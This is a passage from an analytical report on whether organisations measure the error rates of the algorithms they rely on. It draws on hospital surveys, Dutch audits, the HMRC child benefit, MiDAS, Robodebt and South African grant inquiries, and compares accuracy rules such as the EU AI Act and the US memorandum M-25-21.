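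The last column includes hospitals that didn't know. By this measure, the groups' heavier use almost exactly cancels out their better testing. Testing is improving only in the groups, where the share that tested all or most of their models rose from 66% to 76% in a year. Among independent hospitals, the share was 44% in 2023 and 41% in 2024.

Hospitals' use of AI is growing fastest in administration. Among hospitals that use AI, the share using it for billing rose from 36% to 61% between 2023 and 2024, and the share using it for scheduling rose from 51% to 67%. Chang and colleagues note that some of the changes reflect whole hospital groups adopting a tool at once, so a few decisions at head offices may have had a large effect.

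Nong's team found that hospitals using models for billing or outpatient follow-up did less local testing than those using them to predict inpatients' risks. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, the researchers suspect that hospitals wrongly consider administrative tools low-risk. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will miss an appointment, the clinic may double-book the slot, leaving the patient five minutes with the doctor. A billing model may lead a hospital to send someone to a debt collector sooner. Hospitals are also less likely to discover these mistakes by accident. Doctors usually find out eventually that a patient had sepsis, but a patient who gets a rushed appointment has no reason to suspect that a prediction caused it.

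Generative AI, which writes text such as clinical notes, has spread even faster. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of hospitals used it in 2025. The share using generative AI tools built into health records, the only kind counted in 2024, roughly doubled from 32% that year to 61% in 2025. A third of hospitals used AI to summarise patients' charts for handovers between nurses.

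Richwine and colleagues studied which tools hospitals use, not whether hospitals test them. Experience with predictive AI gives some reason for concern about testing. Everson and colleagues found that a third of hospitals using predictive models did none of three checks (accuracy, bias and later monitoring) for most of their models. Of that third, 28% were already using generative AI in 2024. Summaries are also harder to test than scores, because a tester has to decide which omissions matter.

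### Dutch government algorithms

Auditors can inspect a system's records instead of relying on what its owner says. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms and found that three met all its basic requirements (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*). Those three decided whether drivers were medically fit, matched traffic fines to number plates, and checked benefit payments.

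Most of the failures concerned management and security. Six of the nine organisations didn't know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The police hadn't checked their crime-forecasting system for bias. The failure most relevant to accuracy was at the National Office for Identity Data, which had outsourced its software for judging passport photographs and couldn't independently verify that the software judged them correctly.

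*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) explains that the auditors used a risk analysis to choose which algorithms to examine, so the figure of six out of nine can't be used to estimate how many government algorithms are badly run. Passing the audit shows that an organisation has proper controls, but its algorithm may still make many mistakes.

Two years later the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 government organisations for *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024). They reported 433 AI systems, including experiments and systems they had stopped using. For 35% of the systems in use, the organisations didn't know whether the system was performing as expected. In some cases nobody had set a goal to judge it against. About two-thirds of all the systems mainly supported internal work, such as turning speech into text, and did not directly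 affect the public. An unmeasured error rate matters less in such systems than in one that decides who gets benefits.

The organisations also said they had not weighed the opportunities of more than half their systems against the risks. That share may be too high. A chart in the court's full Dutch report, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (Algemene Rekenkamer), appears to show that 28% of systems had no risk assessment and that for another 26% nobody knew whether there was one. Some of the second group may have been assessed, though an assessment that nobody can find is of little use to the staff who rely on the system.

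### Hits that nobody followed up

In 2026 the court audited iTrechter, software that Dutch police use to search for suspicious patterns in data from sensors such as number-plate cameras. The auditors examined how one team uses the software on motorways. When a vehicle matches a profile, the software reports a hit, and officers decide from experience whether to act on it. They need to see other suspicious behaviour before they can use their police powers.

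The auditors checked 48 risks and found that the police handled most of them well or fairly well. A public prosecutor has to approve each profile, no profile may run for more than a year, and officers often discuss the profiles with the people who build them. But the team didn't record what its hits led to. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV* concludes that nobody can tell how many hits officers followed up, or how many of those produced a result.

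The team therefore can't calculate the software's precision, even though its officers see the outcome of every stop they make. They adjust the profiles from experience, but people remember one stop that uncovers stolen goods better than twenty that find nothing. Recording each result would take an officer perhaps a minute, though the team still wouldn't know what it would have found in the cars nobody stopped (the selective labels problem).

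The court reached a similar conclusion about customs checks on military goods and goods with both civilian and military uses. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek* (2026) on foreign trade says the checks comply with international obligations, but that it is hard to establish how far they prevent misuse of the goods abroad. It also calls for improvements to the algorithm customs officers use. The missing information is much harder to get here because the misuse would happen in another country.

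When outsiders measure a system's errors, the result can surprise the people running it. In February 2026 Dutch inspectors reported on the algorithms that the probation service uses in about 44,000 cases a year to help judge whether someone will reoffend. Judges use the resulting reports in sentencing and early-release decisions. The inspectors found that the system was wrong 20% of the time, according to DutchNews.nl (2026), which would be about 8,800 cases a year. The service's director called the findings "very confrontational". The 20% figure doesn't show how many people the system rated too dangerous and how many too safe, and a judge would need to know both.

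### Relying on the vendor

In 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from the company that supplied their health record system. Nong's team found that hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test models locally, probably because building and testing require the same expertise. In McDill's *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (2025), Nong warns that poorer hospitals buy "off the shelf" models that may have been designed for very different patients.

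Organisations that buy from a vendor don't always test less, though. In 2024, 80% of hospitals using Epic, the market leader in records systems, had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 52% of other vendors' customers. Epic has more customers among large hospital groups, which can afford testing. Some hospitals may also have counted tuning Epic's newer sepsis model as a test, although tuning doesn't measure how often the model errs on new patients.

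Outsiders often can't check a company's figures. Nong told Tradeoffs about a 2019 study in which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that a health insurer used to find patients who needed extra support. The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, not how ill the patient was. Black patients often had less access to care, so their care cost less, and they had to be much sicker than white patients to get the same follow-up. Nong pointed out that people learned of this only because the researchers obtained the data and happened to run that analysis.

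### What appeals can show

Appeals also provide information about errors, but a company's reversal rate is easy to mistake for its error rate. Suppose an insurer's software rejects 10,000 claims, 100 people appeal, and 80 of them win. The insurer could say that appeals overturned 0.8% of its rejections, and a critic could say that they overturned 80% of the rejections reviewed, but neither figure is the error rate because 9,900 rejections were never appealed. The number of wrong rejections could be anywhere from 80 to 9,980.

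People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, as are people with the time and confidence to do so. Some appeals succeed because the claimant sends a missing document. In those cases, the software's decision may have been correct based on the original file.

The insurer could check this by having experts review a random sample of 300 rejections that nobody appealed. If they found 30 wrong, that would suggest that about 990 of the 9,900 unappealed rejections were mistakes. Appeals would then have corrected only 80 of about 1,070 mistakes, or one in 13. An insurer that treated the absence of an appeal as proof of a correct decision would greatly overestimate its software's accuracy.

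### Why organisations don't look

Nong says hospitals skip local testing because it costs money and needs technical skills that many of them lack, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Nong also says hospitals underestimate the harm a bad model can do, have no financial incentive to look for it, and don't think anyone requires them to.

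The financial incentive is probably the hardest of these to fix, because an organisation sees the savings from automation in its next budget, while much of the harm from its mistakes falls on other people. In the benefits example, stopping payments was justified if at least 9% of flags were right, counting only the agency's costs, or at least 50%, counting the harm to claimants as well. Suppose officials think that between 15% and 70% of flags are right. If they count only the agency's costs, they will stop the payments whatever a test finds, so paying for the test seems pointless. If they also count the claimants' losses, the test is well worth having because it could change their decision.

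Appeals might correct this by returning some of the cost of wrong flags to the agency. But if only one in a hundred of 49,000 wrongly flagged claimants appeals, the agency pays for 490 appeals, and the low number looks like evidence that the system works.

The Netherlands Court of Audit found that government organisations classified most of their AI systems as "minimal risk". Its vice-president, Ewout Irrgang, pointed out that organisations assess the risk themselves and can avoid extra requirements by choosing a low category. Most of the systems may be low-risk, since so many do internal office work, but we can't establish that from the organisations' own classifications.

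### The organisations' reply

Organisations say they lack the staff for testing. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reports that hospitals need a lot of labour to govern AI tools and keep monitoring them for declining performance. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* (2025) welcomes the fact that most hospitals already evaluate their tools, but acknowledges that some do so more thoroughly than others. Dutch organisations reported that 82 of the 141 AI systems they had abandoned performed as well as expected or better, and that they dropped some because they lacked the capacity to develop them further.

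Cost is a weak excuse for a large organisation not to test its system. If a full investigation takes five hours at £30 an hour, the test of 5,000 benefit claims described earlier would cost £750,000, while the agency in that example believed its system was saving £13.1 million.

Small hospitals have a better case. One might treat 1,000 patients a year, 40 of whom develop sepsis. If its model catches 24 of the 40, the measured sensitivity is 60%, with a 95% interval of 45% to 74%. Four of the 40 might belong to a particular minority, too few to show whether the model works worse for them. The hospital can learn more about false alarms. If the model flagged 150 patients to catch those 24, its precision is 16%, with an interval of 11% to 23%. A year of the hospital's own records would therefore be enough for it to tell nurses that most alerts will be false.

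Switching a system off while someone tests it can also do harm. When the Dutch Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had to do more by hand and got fewer warnings of possible misuse. Nong says hospitals with few resources face "two bad choices", which are to use tools they can't validate or to avoid AI and perhaps miss something that would help their patients. She suggests giving them shared technical help, as the US government did through regional centres when hospitals were adopting electronic records. Such a centre could also pool results from similar small hospitals. Ten hospitals like the one above would together have 400 sepsis cases a year. If the measured sensitivity were 60%, the interval would narrow to between 55% and 65%, although a failure at one hospital might not show up in the average.

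## Official inquiries into systems that failed

Organisations that test too little may still be using accurate software. In the four cases below, the errors were serious enough that auditors, judges or a royal commission examined what officials had known and done. These cases are a selected sample, because inquiries are held only into failures that someone has noticed. They can show how organisations come to rely on bad outputs, but not how often this happens.

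### The child benefit pilot

HMRC, the UK tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but HMRC may hear nothing from a family between the first claim and the child's sixteenth birthday, so it can keep paying people who have moved abroad. In 2021 it began talks with the Home Office, the interior ministry, about using travel records to find them.

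The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) records what followed. The Home Office warned that its records could not by themselves show where anyone lived. They came mainly from passenger details that airlines send before departure, so they included people who had booked a flight and never boarded it. HMRC therefore added checks of its own to a pilot that ran from March to December 2024:

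1. HMRC sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants.
2. The Home Office compared them with airline records for the previous 12 months and returned 4,262 people who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.
3. HMRC removed 79 of them for simple reasons, such as a death or an enquiry already under way.
4. Experienced staff searched payroll records for signs that the others were still working in the UK. This removed 527 people, or 12% of the matches.
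5. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. It ended the claims of people who didn't reply.

HMRC found that 61% of these 3,656 claimants were ineligible. Without the payroll check, the figure would have been 54%. The rate in its other child benefit enquiries was 50%, so the travel data looked useful. But even this pilot stopped payments to 1,411 eligible families.

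HMRC at first gave Parliament a higher success rate, writing in November 2025 that nearly three-quarters of the pilot's enquiries had found ineligible claims. This is according to a summary of the letter on Beyond the Vote, a site that covers parliamentary documents (*Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee*, 2025). Appeals probably explain the difference. *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* (Dunton, 2025) puts the number of claimants removed at 2,600. About 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were later overturned, according to the news site The Detail (*‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*). Taking 14% from 2,600 leaves about 2,240, almost exactly the number the National Audit Office counted.

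### What changed in the rollout

HMRC began using the travel data on a larger scale in August 2025. It had planned to give the work to staff experienced in checking tax credits, but they weren't available in time, so it used temporary staff. HMRC thought the payroll check was too complicated for the temporary staff because it needs judgment, since a company pension or a foreign employer can look like a job in the UK. At a workshop in May 2025, operations staff, analysts and policy officials had moved the check to the end of the process, so that it took place after HMRC had suspended the payments.

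HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, told MPs in January 2026 that the purpose had been to "streamline" the process (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). The National Audit Office later identified staffing as the key reason.

The search also widened from one year of travel records to five. Nobody at HMRC had planned this, and nobody noticed until after the rollout had begun, because about the same share of claimants matched as before. A long absence four years ago is weak evidence of where a family lives now. Some of the children hadn't been born at the time of the supposed absence.

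The third change made mistakes harder to correct. HMRC sent a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions to everyone whose records showed a trip to the European Economic Area, probably most of the claimants involved. The pilot's letter had been six pages long. HMRC didn't test the new one or show it to its own customer-service specialists.

No single official was responsible for the project, and nobody formally assessed the risk of these changes. HMRC had estimated that the eligible people caught up in it would make up fewer than 1% of all recipients, and that each would face a "small additional administrational burden". The percentage was right, since the project caught up about 14,400 of 6.9 million families, or 0.2%. But so few claimants emigrate that most of the flags could still be wrong.

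### 23,794 suspensions

The rollout started slowly, with about 2,000 suspensions by mid-September. HMRC then sped up, although it had closed only about 240 of those cases and so had little idea how the rest would turn out. Calls from claimants rose sharply in early October. HMRC says it realised around mid-October that it had to act, yet it opened 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week. By the time it stopped at the end of the month, it had suspended payments on 23,794 claims.

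The families affected by HMRC's child benefit checks included one whose child had a seizure at the departure gate, The Detail reports. After sending 23,489 letters, HMRC still said it was "confident that the majority have been suspended correctly", in a statement reproduced in Revenuebenefits' *hmrc child benefit checks*. According to an internal document, 64% of the claimants were expected to prove ineligible.

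HMRC then brought back a simpler payroll check, which restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. HMRC let other claimants confirm their eligibility by phone, without documents, and gave them four more weeks to reply.

Families in Northern Ireland fared worst. Many fly out of Belfast and return through Dublin, and nobody records them crossing the land border. Marks (2026) wrote to the Treasury Committee in September that 744 of the 826 Northern Irish claimants with enquiries, or 90%, had been eligible.

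Jonathan Athow, a director general at HMRC, told the Treasury Committee that the pilot had probably included only about 140 Northern Irish cases, perhaps too few to reveal the problem. But 140 cases would have been enough to reveal a problem of this size. If 90% of them had been eligible, HMRC would have seen about 126 eligible claimants, compared with about 55 at the pilot's overall rate. The payroll check may have hidden part of the problem by removing people with jobs, but HMRC could have checked by breaking down the pilot's results by region.

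### Why the reported error rate kept changing

HMRC's figures for wrongly suspended claims rose from 15% to 63% and then to almost 72%, before falling to about 60%. The figures that Marks published in September 2026 show how far the earlier ones were out:

| End of month | Eligible, as reported at the time | Eligible, corrected | Ineligible, corrected | Still open, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
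| October 2025 | 3,673 (15%) | 2,500 | 600 | 20,800 |
| November 2025 | 14,994 (63%) | 10,800 | 1,000 | 12,000 |
| December 2025 | 17,048 (72%) | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| February 2026 | 13,700 (58%) | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 |
| July 2026 | 14,400 (61%) | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 |

The percentages rose at first mainly because HMRC was closing cases. Each is a share of all the suspended claims, so it grew as HMRC confirmed more people as eligible. The number confirmed later fell from 17,048 to 13,700, which closing more cases can't explain, because it wouldn't reduce that number.

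HMRC's earlier totals wrongly included people whom it had assessed but whose payments it had never suspended, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). HMRC seems to have added these people to the number of eligible claimants while still dividing by the 23,794 suspended claims. On the corrected figures, only about 54% of suspended claimants had been confirmed as eligible by the end of December.

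Reporting the share of closed cases decided in the claimant's favour would have misled MPs even more. That share fell from about 92% at the end of December to 59% two months later. Eligible families had replied quickly because they wanted their money back, while HMRC waited until January and February to close most of the cases in which nobody had replied.

Even the final figures depend on imperfect evidence of who was eligible. Some of the 14,400 people confirmed as eligible may have moved abroad and said otherwise on the phone. Some of the 9,300 found ineligible may live in the UK but have never received or answered the letter. The number found ineligible fell by about 300 between March and July as claimants asked HMRC to reconsider.

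Sources also differ on the number of families affected. A summary on the National Audit Office's website says that HMRC suspended payments to "over 8000" eligible claimants, a figure that seems to exclude the 5,327 whose payments the payroll check restored.

### How much the payroll check mattered

The missing payroll check, the focus of press coverage and HMRC's apologies, explains only part of the drop in accuracy. By April 2026 HMRC had confirmed 9,010 of the 23,794 claimants as ineligible, or 38%. If it had removed the 5,327 people with payroll records before suspending anyone, the share would have been 49%, still well below the pilot's 61%.

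HMRC attributes the lower figure to its decision to accept confirmation by phone. The National Audit Office agrees that this probably made it easier to confirm eligibility. The five-year search may also have brought in more people who had returned long before. HMRC changed so much at once that nobody can say how much each change contributed.

### Savings and the cost of suspending first

Based on the pilot, HMRC projected savings of £366 million over five years and a return of about £14 for every £1 spent. The government usually expects at least £3. The first rollout saved an estimated £60 million, compared with the £128 million expected for the first year. The £60 million estimate works out at about £6,300 for each ineligible claim, which is more than four years of payments for one child, so it must include several years of payments.

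The 14:1 figure counts only HMRC's spending as a cost. It leaves out the work families did to prove their eligibility and the rent or food they went without. HMRC couldn't say how long eligible families had waited on average for their payments to resume. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, and it pointed to the low number of complaints. But few people complain to an office that has just started paying them again, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of the harm.

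HMRC could have found the same ineligible claims by writing to families before suspending their payments, so the £60 million doesn't justify suspending first. Waiting a month would have meant paying about 9,300 ineligible families for one month longer. An average family on child benefit has 1.7 children and receives about £170 a month, so the delay would have cost about £1.6 million, or £110 for each of the 14,400 eligible families. Suspending first was worthwhile only if it harmed those families by less than £110 each on average. The true limit may be lower, since HMRC can try to recover overpayments. By the cost threshold set out earlier, the flags were accurate enough to justify a letter, but probably not an immediate suspension.

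### HMRC's defence

HMRC says it made no automated decisions. Staff suspended each payment by hand, following guidance, and other staff weighed the claimant's evidence before ending a claim. But staff who suspended a payment without checking payroll records had little to go on except the travel match, and nobody had yet gathered the evidence that could have shown the match was wrong.

Athow told the Treasury Committee that HMRC had always known that the travel data were imperfect and should only be used to start an enquiry. HMRC followed this sound principle when deciding whether to end a claim, but not when deciding whether to pay the family during the enquiry.

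HMRC's stronger argument is that it was tackling a real problem. It estimates that error and fraud in child benefit cost £270 million a year, and the exercise found thousands of people who were no longer entitled to the benefit. Asking all 6.9 million families to regularly reconfirm their eligibility would have burdened far more people. HMRC also changed its approach within two to four weeks of noticing the problem with the exercise, commissioned an internal audit and backdated the payments it restored. The National Audit Office accepts much of this and urges HMRC not to give up on new methods.

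### The second rollout

HMRC started again in March 2026. It now checks payroll records first and gives claimants a month to reply before it suspends anything. It has shortened the forms and added ferry and Channel Tunnel records. It excludes Northern Irish families whose records show them leaving through Ireland, and cases where the child was born after the absence.

By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries under the new rules and closed about 650, according to Marks. Almost half of the closed cases were ineligible. The final share could be higher, because in the first rollout eligible families' cases closed first. HMRC has already ended the close supervision it called "hypercare" and made the process routine, although it knew the outcome of only about one enquiry in six.

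Marks now expects savings below the £350 million that HMRC forecast in 2024. To make up some of the difference, HMRC may search a longer period of travel records, this time with a safeguard against absences that predate the claim. It could test this search on a few hundred claimants and investigate them before it suspends any payments. MPs have opened another inquiry, the Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026).

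### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, software that let it accuse people of fraud and find them guilty without anyone at the agency looking at the case.

MiDAS compared what people had told the agency with wage records from employers. If the two differed, it sent the person a questionnaire and allowed ten days for a reply. Many of the recipients had stopped claiming and no longer checked the online accounts where the questionnaires arrived. If they didn't answer, MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud. The agency then demanded repayment of the benefit plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

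Some of the mismatches arose because employers reported wages by the quarter and the software could spread them evenly over the weeks. Someone who worked for six weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits could therefore seem to have been earning while unemployed.

The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made alone and concluded that 93% were wrong. A wider review, finished in 2017, covered about 62,000 findings made between October 2013 and August 2015, and reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70%. Both percentages are correct, but they have different denominators. The first review covered only automatic findings, and only those the agency had re-examined by then. The wider one included further automatic findings and about 22,600 in which staff had played some part:

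| Findings in the wider review | Number | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Made by software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Made with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Involving staff did not guarantee accurate decisions, since the error rate was still 44%, which is very high for accusations of fraud. The rate was lower than in cases without staff, but that doesn't prove that staff corrected half the mistakes, because they may have received different kinds of cases.

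Neither review measured how often MiDAS was right about overpayments. The agency reversed fraud findings against some people who had probably been overpaid through an honest mistake. MiDAS treated a mismatch as evidence of dishonesty, so it failed on validity as well as accuracy.

The agency could have discovered the high error rate almost at once. If 93% of findings are wrong, a supervisor who investigates ten at random has only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of finding fewer than six mistakes. But the agency kept making automatic findings for almost two years, and stopped in 2015 as lawsuits began.

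In 2022 Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action, after the state's Supreme Court ruled that the claimants could seek damages. The settlement came on top of earlier refunds and covered only people whose money the state had taken, some of whom had waited almost nine years. They were a smaller group than everyone affected by the 44,000 reversed findings.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme also spread people's earnings evenly over time, but on a much larger scale. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme could compel evidence, and its July 2023 report gave a detailed account of what officials had been told and when.

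Australians on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, and their payment for that fortnight depended on the amount. The tax office held records of what employers had paid people over a year or part of one. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared those records with the earnings people had reported, and where they differed, it asked people to explain. If they didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips that were sometimes years old, the system divided the tax office's figure equally among the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

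For example, a student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stop work and correctly claim benefits for the other 13 fortnights. The student's annual income would be A$13,000, an average of A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, using the average would produce an apparent overpayment of (500 − 150) × 0.5 = A$175 in each of the 13 fortnights, a debt of A$2,275, even though the student owed nothing.

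Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits have irregular work. It can also understate a debt if someone earned most of their income for the year while on benefits and didn't report it. Simple arithmetic was therefore enough to find the fault before anyone had measured an error rate.

Before Robodebt, staff used differences in the tax records mainly to choose cases, then asked employers what a person had earned and when. They handled about 20,000 cases a year. Under Robodebt, recipients had to provide these details themselves, which let the department start about 20,000 cases a week.

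Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. In 2014 lawyers and policy staff at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, advised that averaging didn't fit legislation that assessed income by the fortnight. The 2015 Cabinet proposal nevertheless said no new legislation was needed. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that the department couldn't prove a debt with averages alone. The department didn't appeal, which would have brought the question before a higher body, and continued to use averages in other cases. In 2018 an outside law firm gave a draft opinion that the practice was unlawful, and officials left it as a draft.

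In early 2017 the government said that about one letter in five led to no debt, and argued that this showed the process was working because those people had simply explained the difference. The figure sounded like an error rate, but it counted only people who had managed to clear themselves. If someone didn't reply and the system raised a false debt, that case counted among the other four in five.

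The central fault was that the scheme was unlawful, whatever its accuracy. The law required the department to calculate what each person had earned in each fortnight, and an average isn't evidence of that. Even where the average gave the right amount, the department had no legal basis for demanding it.

In November 2019, the government stopped raising debts based on averages alone, after the Solicitor-General had given advice and while it faced a test case it expected to lose. In 2021, the Federal Court found that the Commonwealth had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and approved a settlement that included A$112 million in compensation. Australia has since begun considering new rules for automated decisions.

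### South Africa's relief grant

The South African courts considered a system that kept people from getting a grant. The government introduced the grant, called Social Relief of Distress, during the pandemic for adults with almost no income, who could apply only online. It was worth R370 a month (about US$20) at the time of the judgment. Each month the South African Social Security Agency checked applicants against government databases and their bank accounts, and rejected those who seemed to have received more than R624.

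A deposit isn't always income. A woman might borrow money from her sister for a funeral, or receive money that belongs to a neighbour who has no bank account, and the check could count either as her own means. An applicant who appealed couldn't submit new evidence to show what the money was, so the appeal could repeat the original mistake.

The campaign group #PayTheGrants and the Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, challenged these rules. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled largely in their favour. It found that the rules defined income too broadly, that accepting only online applications unfairly excluded people, and that applicants must be able to respond to the database results. The government had defended automated checks as a quick way to handle millions of applications and prevent fraud. Those are serious reasons to use the checks to select cases, but much weaker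 reasons to refuse to look at a bank statement or letter afterwards.

The government appealed. Under South African law an appeal normally suspends a court's order, so the High Court ruling didn't immediately change how the agency assessed applicants.

### Comparing the four cases

| | What officials measured | Which check was missing | Who bore the errors | What ended the practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
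| HMRC | Ineligible claims in a pilot, then in the rollout | Payroll records, before suspension | About 14,400 eligible families | Calls, press reports and MPs, after three months |
| MiDAS | Wrong fraud findings, but only afterwards | Staff review of each accusation | People behind about 44,000 reversed findings | Lawsuits, after almost two years |
| Robodebt | Letters that led to no debt | Earnings details from employers | About 433,000 people | A test case and legal advice, after more than four years |
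| South African grant | No error rate was central to the ruling | New evidence on appeal | Applicants wrongly refused | A court ruling, then under appeal |

HMRC was the only one of the four known to have run a proper pilot that produced a useful hit rate. Officials then took confidence from the pilot in a different process, which used other staff, a longer search and no payroll check at the start. A certificate valid only for a particular version and use, like the one described earlier, would have lapsed before the first letter went out.

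In three of the cases, officials or software treated a failure to reply as confirmation that the system was right. This makes a system look more accurate than it is, because every unanswered letter is counted as a correct decision. HMRC's assumption was the most defensible, since a family that has emigrated probably won't answer a letter sent to its old address. In Michigan and Australia, a missing reply was no evidence of what someone had earned. An agency can check whether its system was right about people who didn't reply by tracing a random sample of them.

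Better testing before launch could have prevented most of the harm in Michigan and much of it in Britain, because officials in both places were wrong about how often the systems' flags were correct. It would have helped less in Australia, where officials had already been advised that the method didn't fit the law. In South Africa, a test that measured decisions against the agency's own definition of income would have counted many of the wrongful refusals as correct.

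## Laws and proposals that require proof of accuracy

None of the agencies in those four inquiries had to show an outsider how often its system was wrong before relying on it. Several governments now require some proof of accuracy, or have proposed to. The rules differ in who tests the system, what the test must show and what happens if the system does badly, but none of the main ones sets a maximum error rate.

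| Rule | Who tests | What they must show | If the system falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Usually the developer | "Appropriate" accuracy, declared to buyers | Correction, withdrawal or a fine, from December 2027 at the earliest |
| US federal memorandum on high-impact AI | The agency using it | Expected results in real use | The agency stops using it, unless it grants itself a waiver |
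| Canada's directive | The federal department using it | That the data don't unfairly affect outcomes | Internal measures, not fines |
| New York City hiring law | An independent auditor | Selection rates by sex and race | Nothing, as long as the employer publishes the results |
| California health insurance law | The insurer | Periodic review of accuracy | Penalties from state regulators |
| Draft US Rule of Evidence 707 | The party offering the evidence | That the method is probably reliable | The judge excludes the evidence |

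### Testing before use

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which tells US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before they use it. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. The test must reflect the results the agency expects in real use. If a vendor won't share its code or data, the agency has to submit cases to the system and observe the outputs. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the AI.

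The memorandum lets each agency decide how accurate its systems must be. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The second ground is broad enough that an American agency short of experienced staff, the problem that led HMRC to move its payroll check, might ask for a waiver. The agency would still have to give written reasons, report the waiver to the budget office and publish a summary.

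An agency might also avoid the rules by arguing that a score is only one factor in its decisions. The Spanish police could make this argument about VioGén, although officers seldom change its risk levels.

Canada's directive on automated decision-making has applied to federal departments since 2019. A department fills in a questionnaire that gives its system an impact level from I to IV. It must test the data for bias before launch. From level II upwards, it must also have qualified experts review the system, and it must publish at least a summary of their findings. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. The department answers the questionnaire itself, so it has an incentive to choose a low level, the same incentive that the Dutch auditors noticed.

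The Algorithmic Accountability Act would require large American companies to test how well software performs when they use it in decisions about matters such as credit, jobs and housing. They would have to send summaries to the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator. Members of Congress first introduced the bill in 2019 and reintroduced it most recently in 2025, but it has not passed.

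Laws limited to AI could miss some of the worst failures. Robodebt divided a year's income by the number of fortnights, and the EU AI Act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Canada's directive covers such software. Landau and colleagues also made their recommendations on government systems "deliberately agnostic" about technology, because they expect agencies to keep using simple automated techniques for at least another ten years. Their test is whether a system affects individuals, which makes more sense than asking whether it counts as AI, because a claimant loses the same money either way.

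### A declared error rate

The EU AI Act goes furthest towards making developers publish their accuracy figures. It classes many systems used in benefits, credit, hiring, policing and medicine as high-risk. Article 9 requires developers to test these systems before sale against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", and developers must state in the instructions for use what that level is and how they measured it.

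A buyer could therefore learn a system's error rate without testing it, but the declared figure may not be the one the buyer needs. The developer of the invented fraud system described earlier could declare its 90% accuracy and leave out its 32% precision. Even if the developer declared the precision, that figure would apply only where the same share of claims was fraudulent. If that share fell from 5% to 1% while the sensitivity and false positive rate stayed the same, precision would fall to about 8%. Standards bodies are working on common methods of measurement, and their slow progress was one reason the EU delayed the rules.

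An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An organisation that buys a hiring tool in 2026 could therefore use it for years without receiving a declared error rate.

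Article 14 requires developers to design each high-risk system so that its human overseers can understand its limits, override it and "remain aware" of automation bias. This is one of the few laws to name automation bias. But a reviewer who is aware of the bias can still miss most of a system's wrong flags, and the article doesn't require anyone to measure how many reviewers catch.

The rule for identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical features is stricter. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities. The benefit of the second check depends almost entirely on the reviewers working independently. If each reviewer wrongly confirms half of all false matches, a quarter get past two independent reviewers, but half get through if the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and always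 agrees.

### Outside certification

Developers can assess most of these high-risk systems themselves, including those for benefits, credit scores and hiring. They check the system against the Act, sign a declaration that it conforms and register it. A developer of biometric software needs an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless it has fully applied the EU's agreed technical standards. Medical AI goes through the existing approval system for medical devices, in which a notified body assesses all but the lowest-risk products. If a system later turns out not to comply, the developer must correct or withdraw it, and authorities can fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

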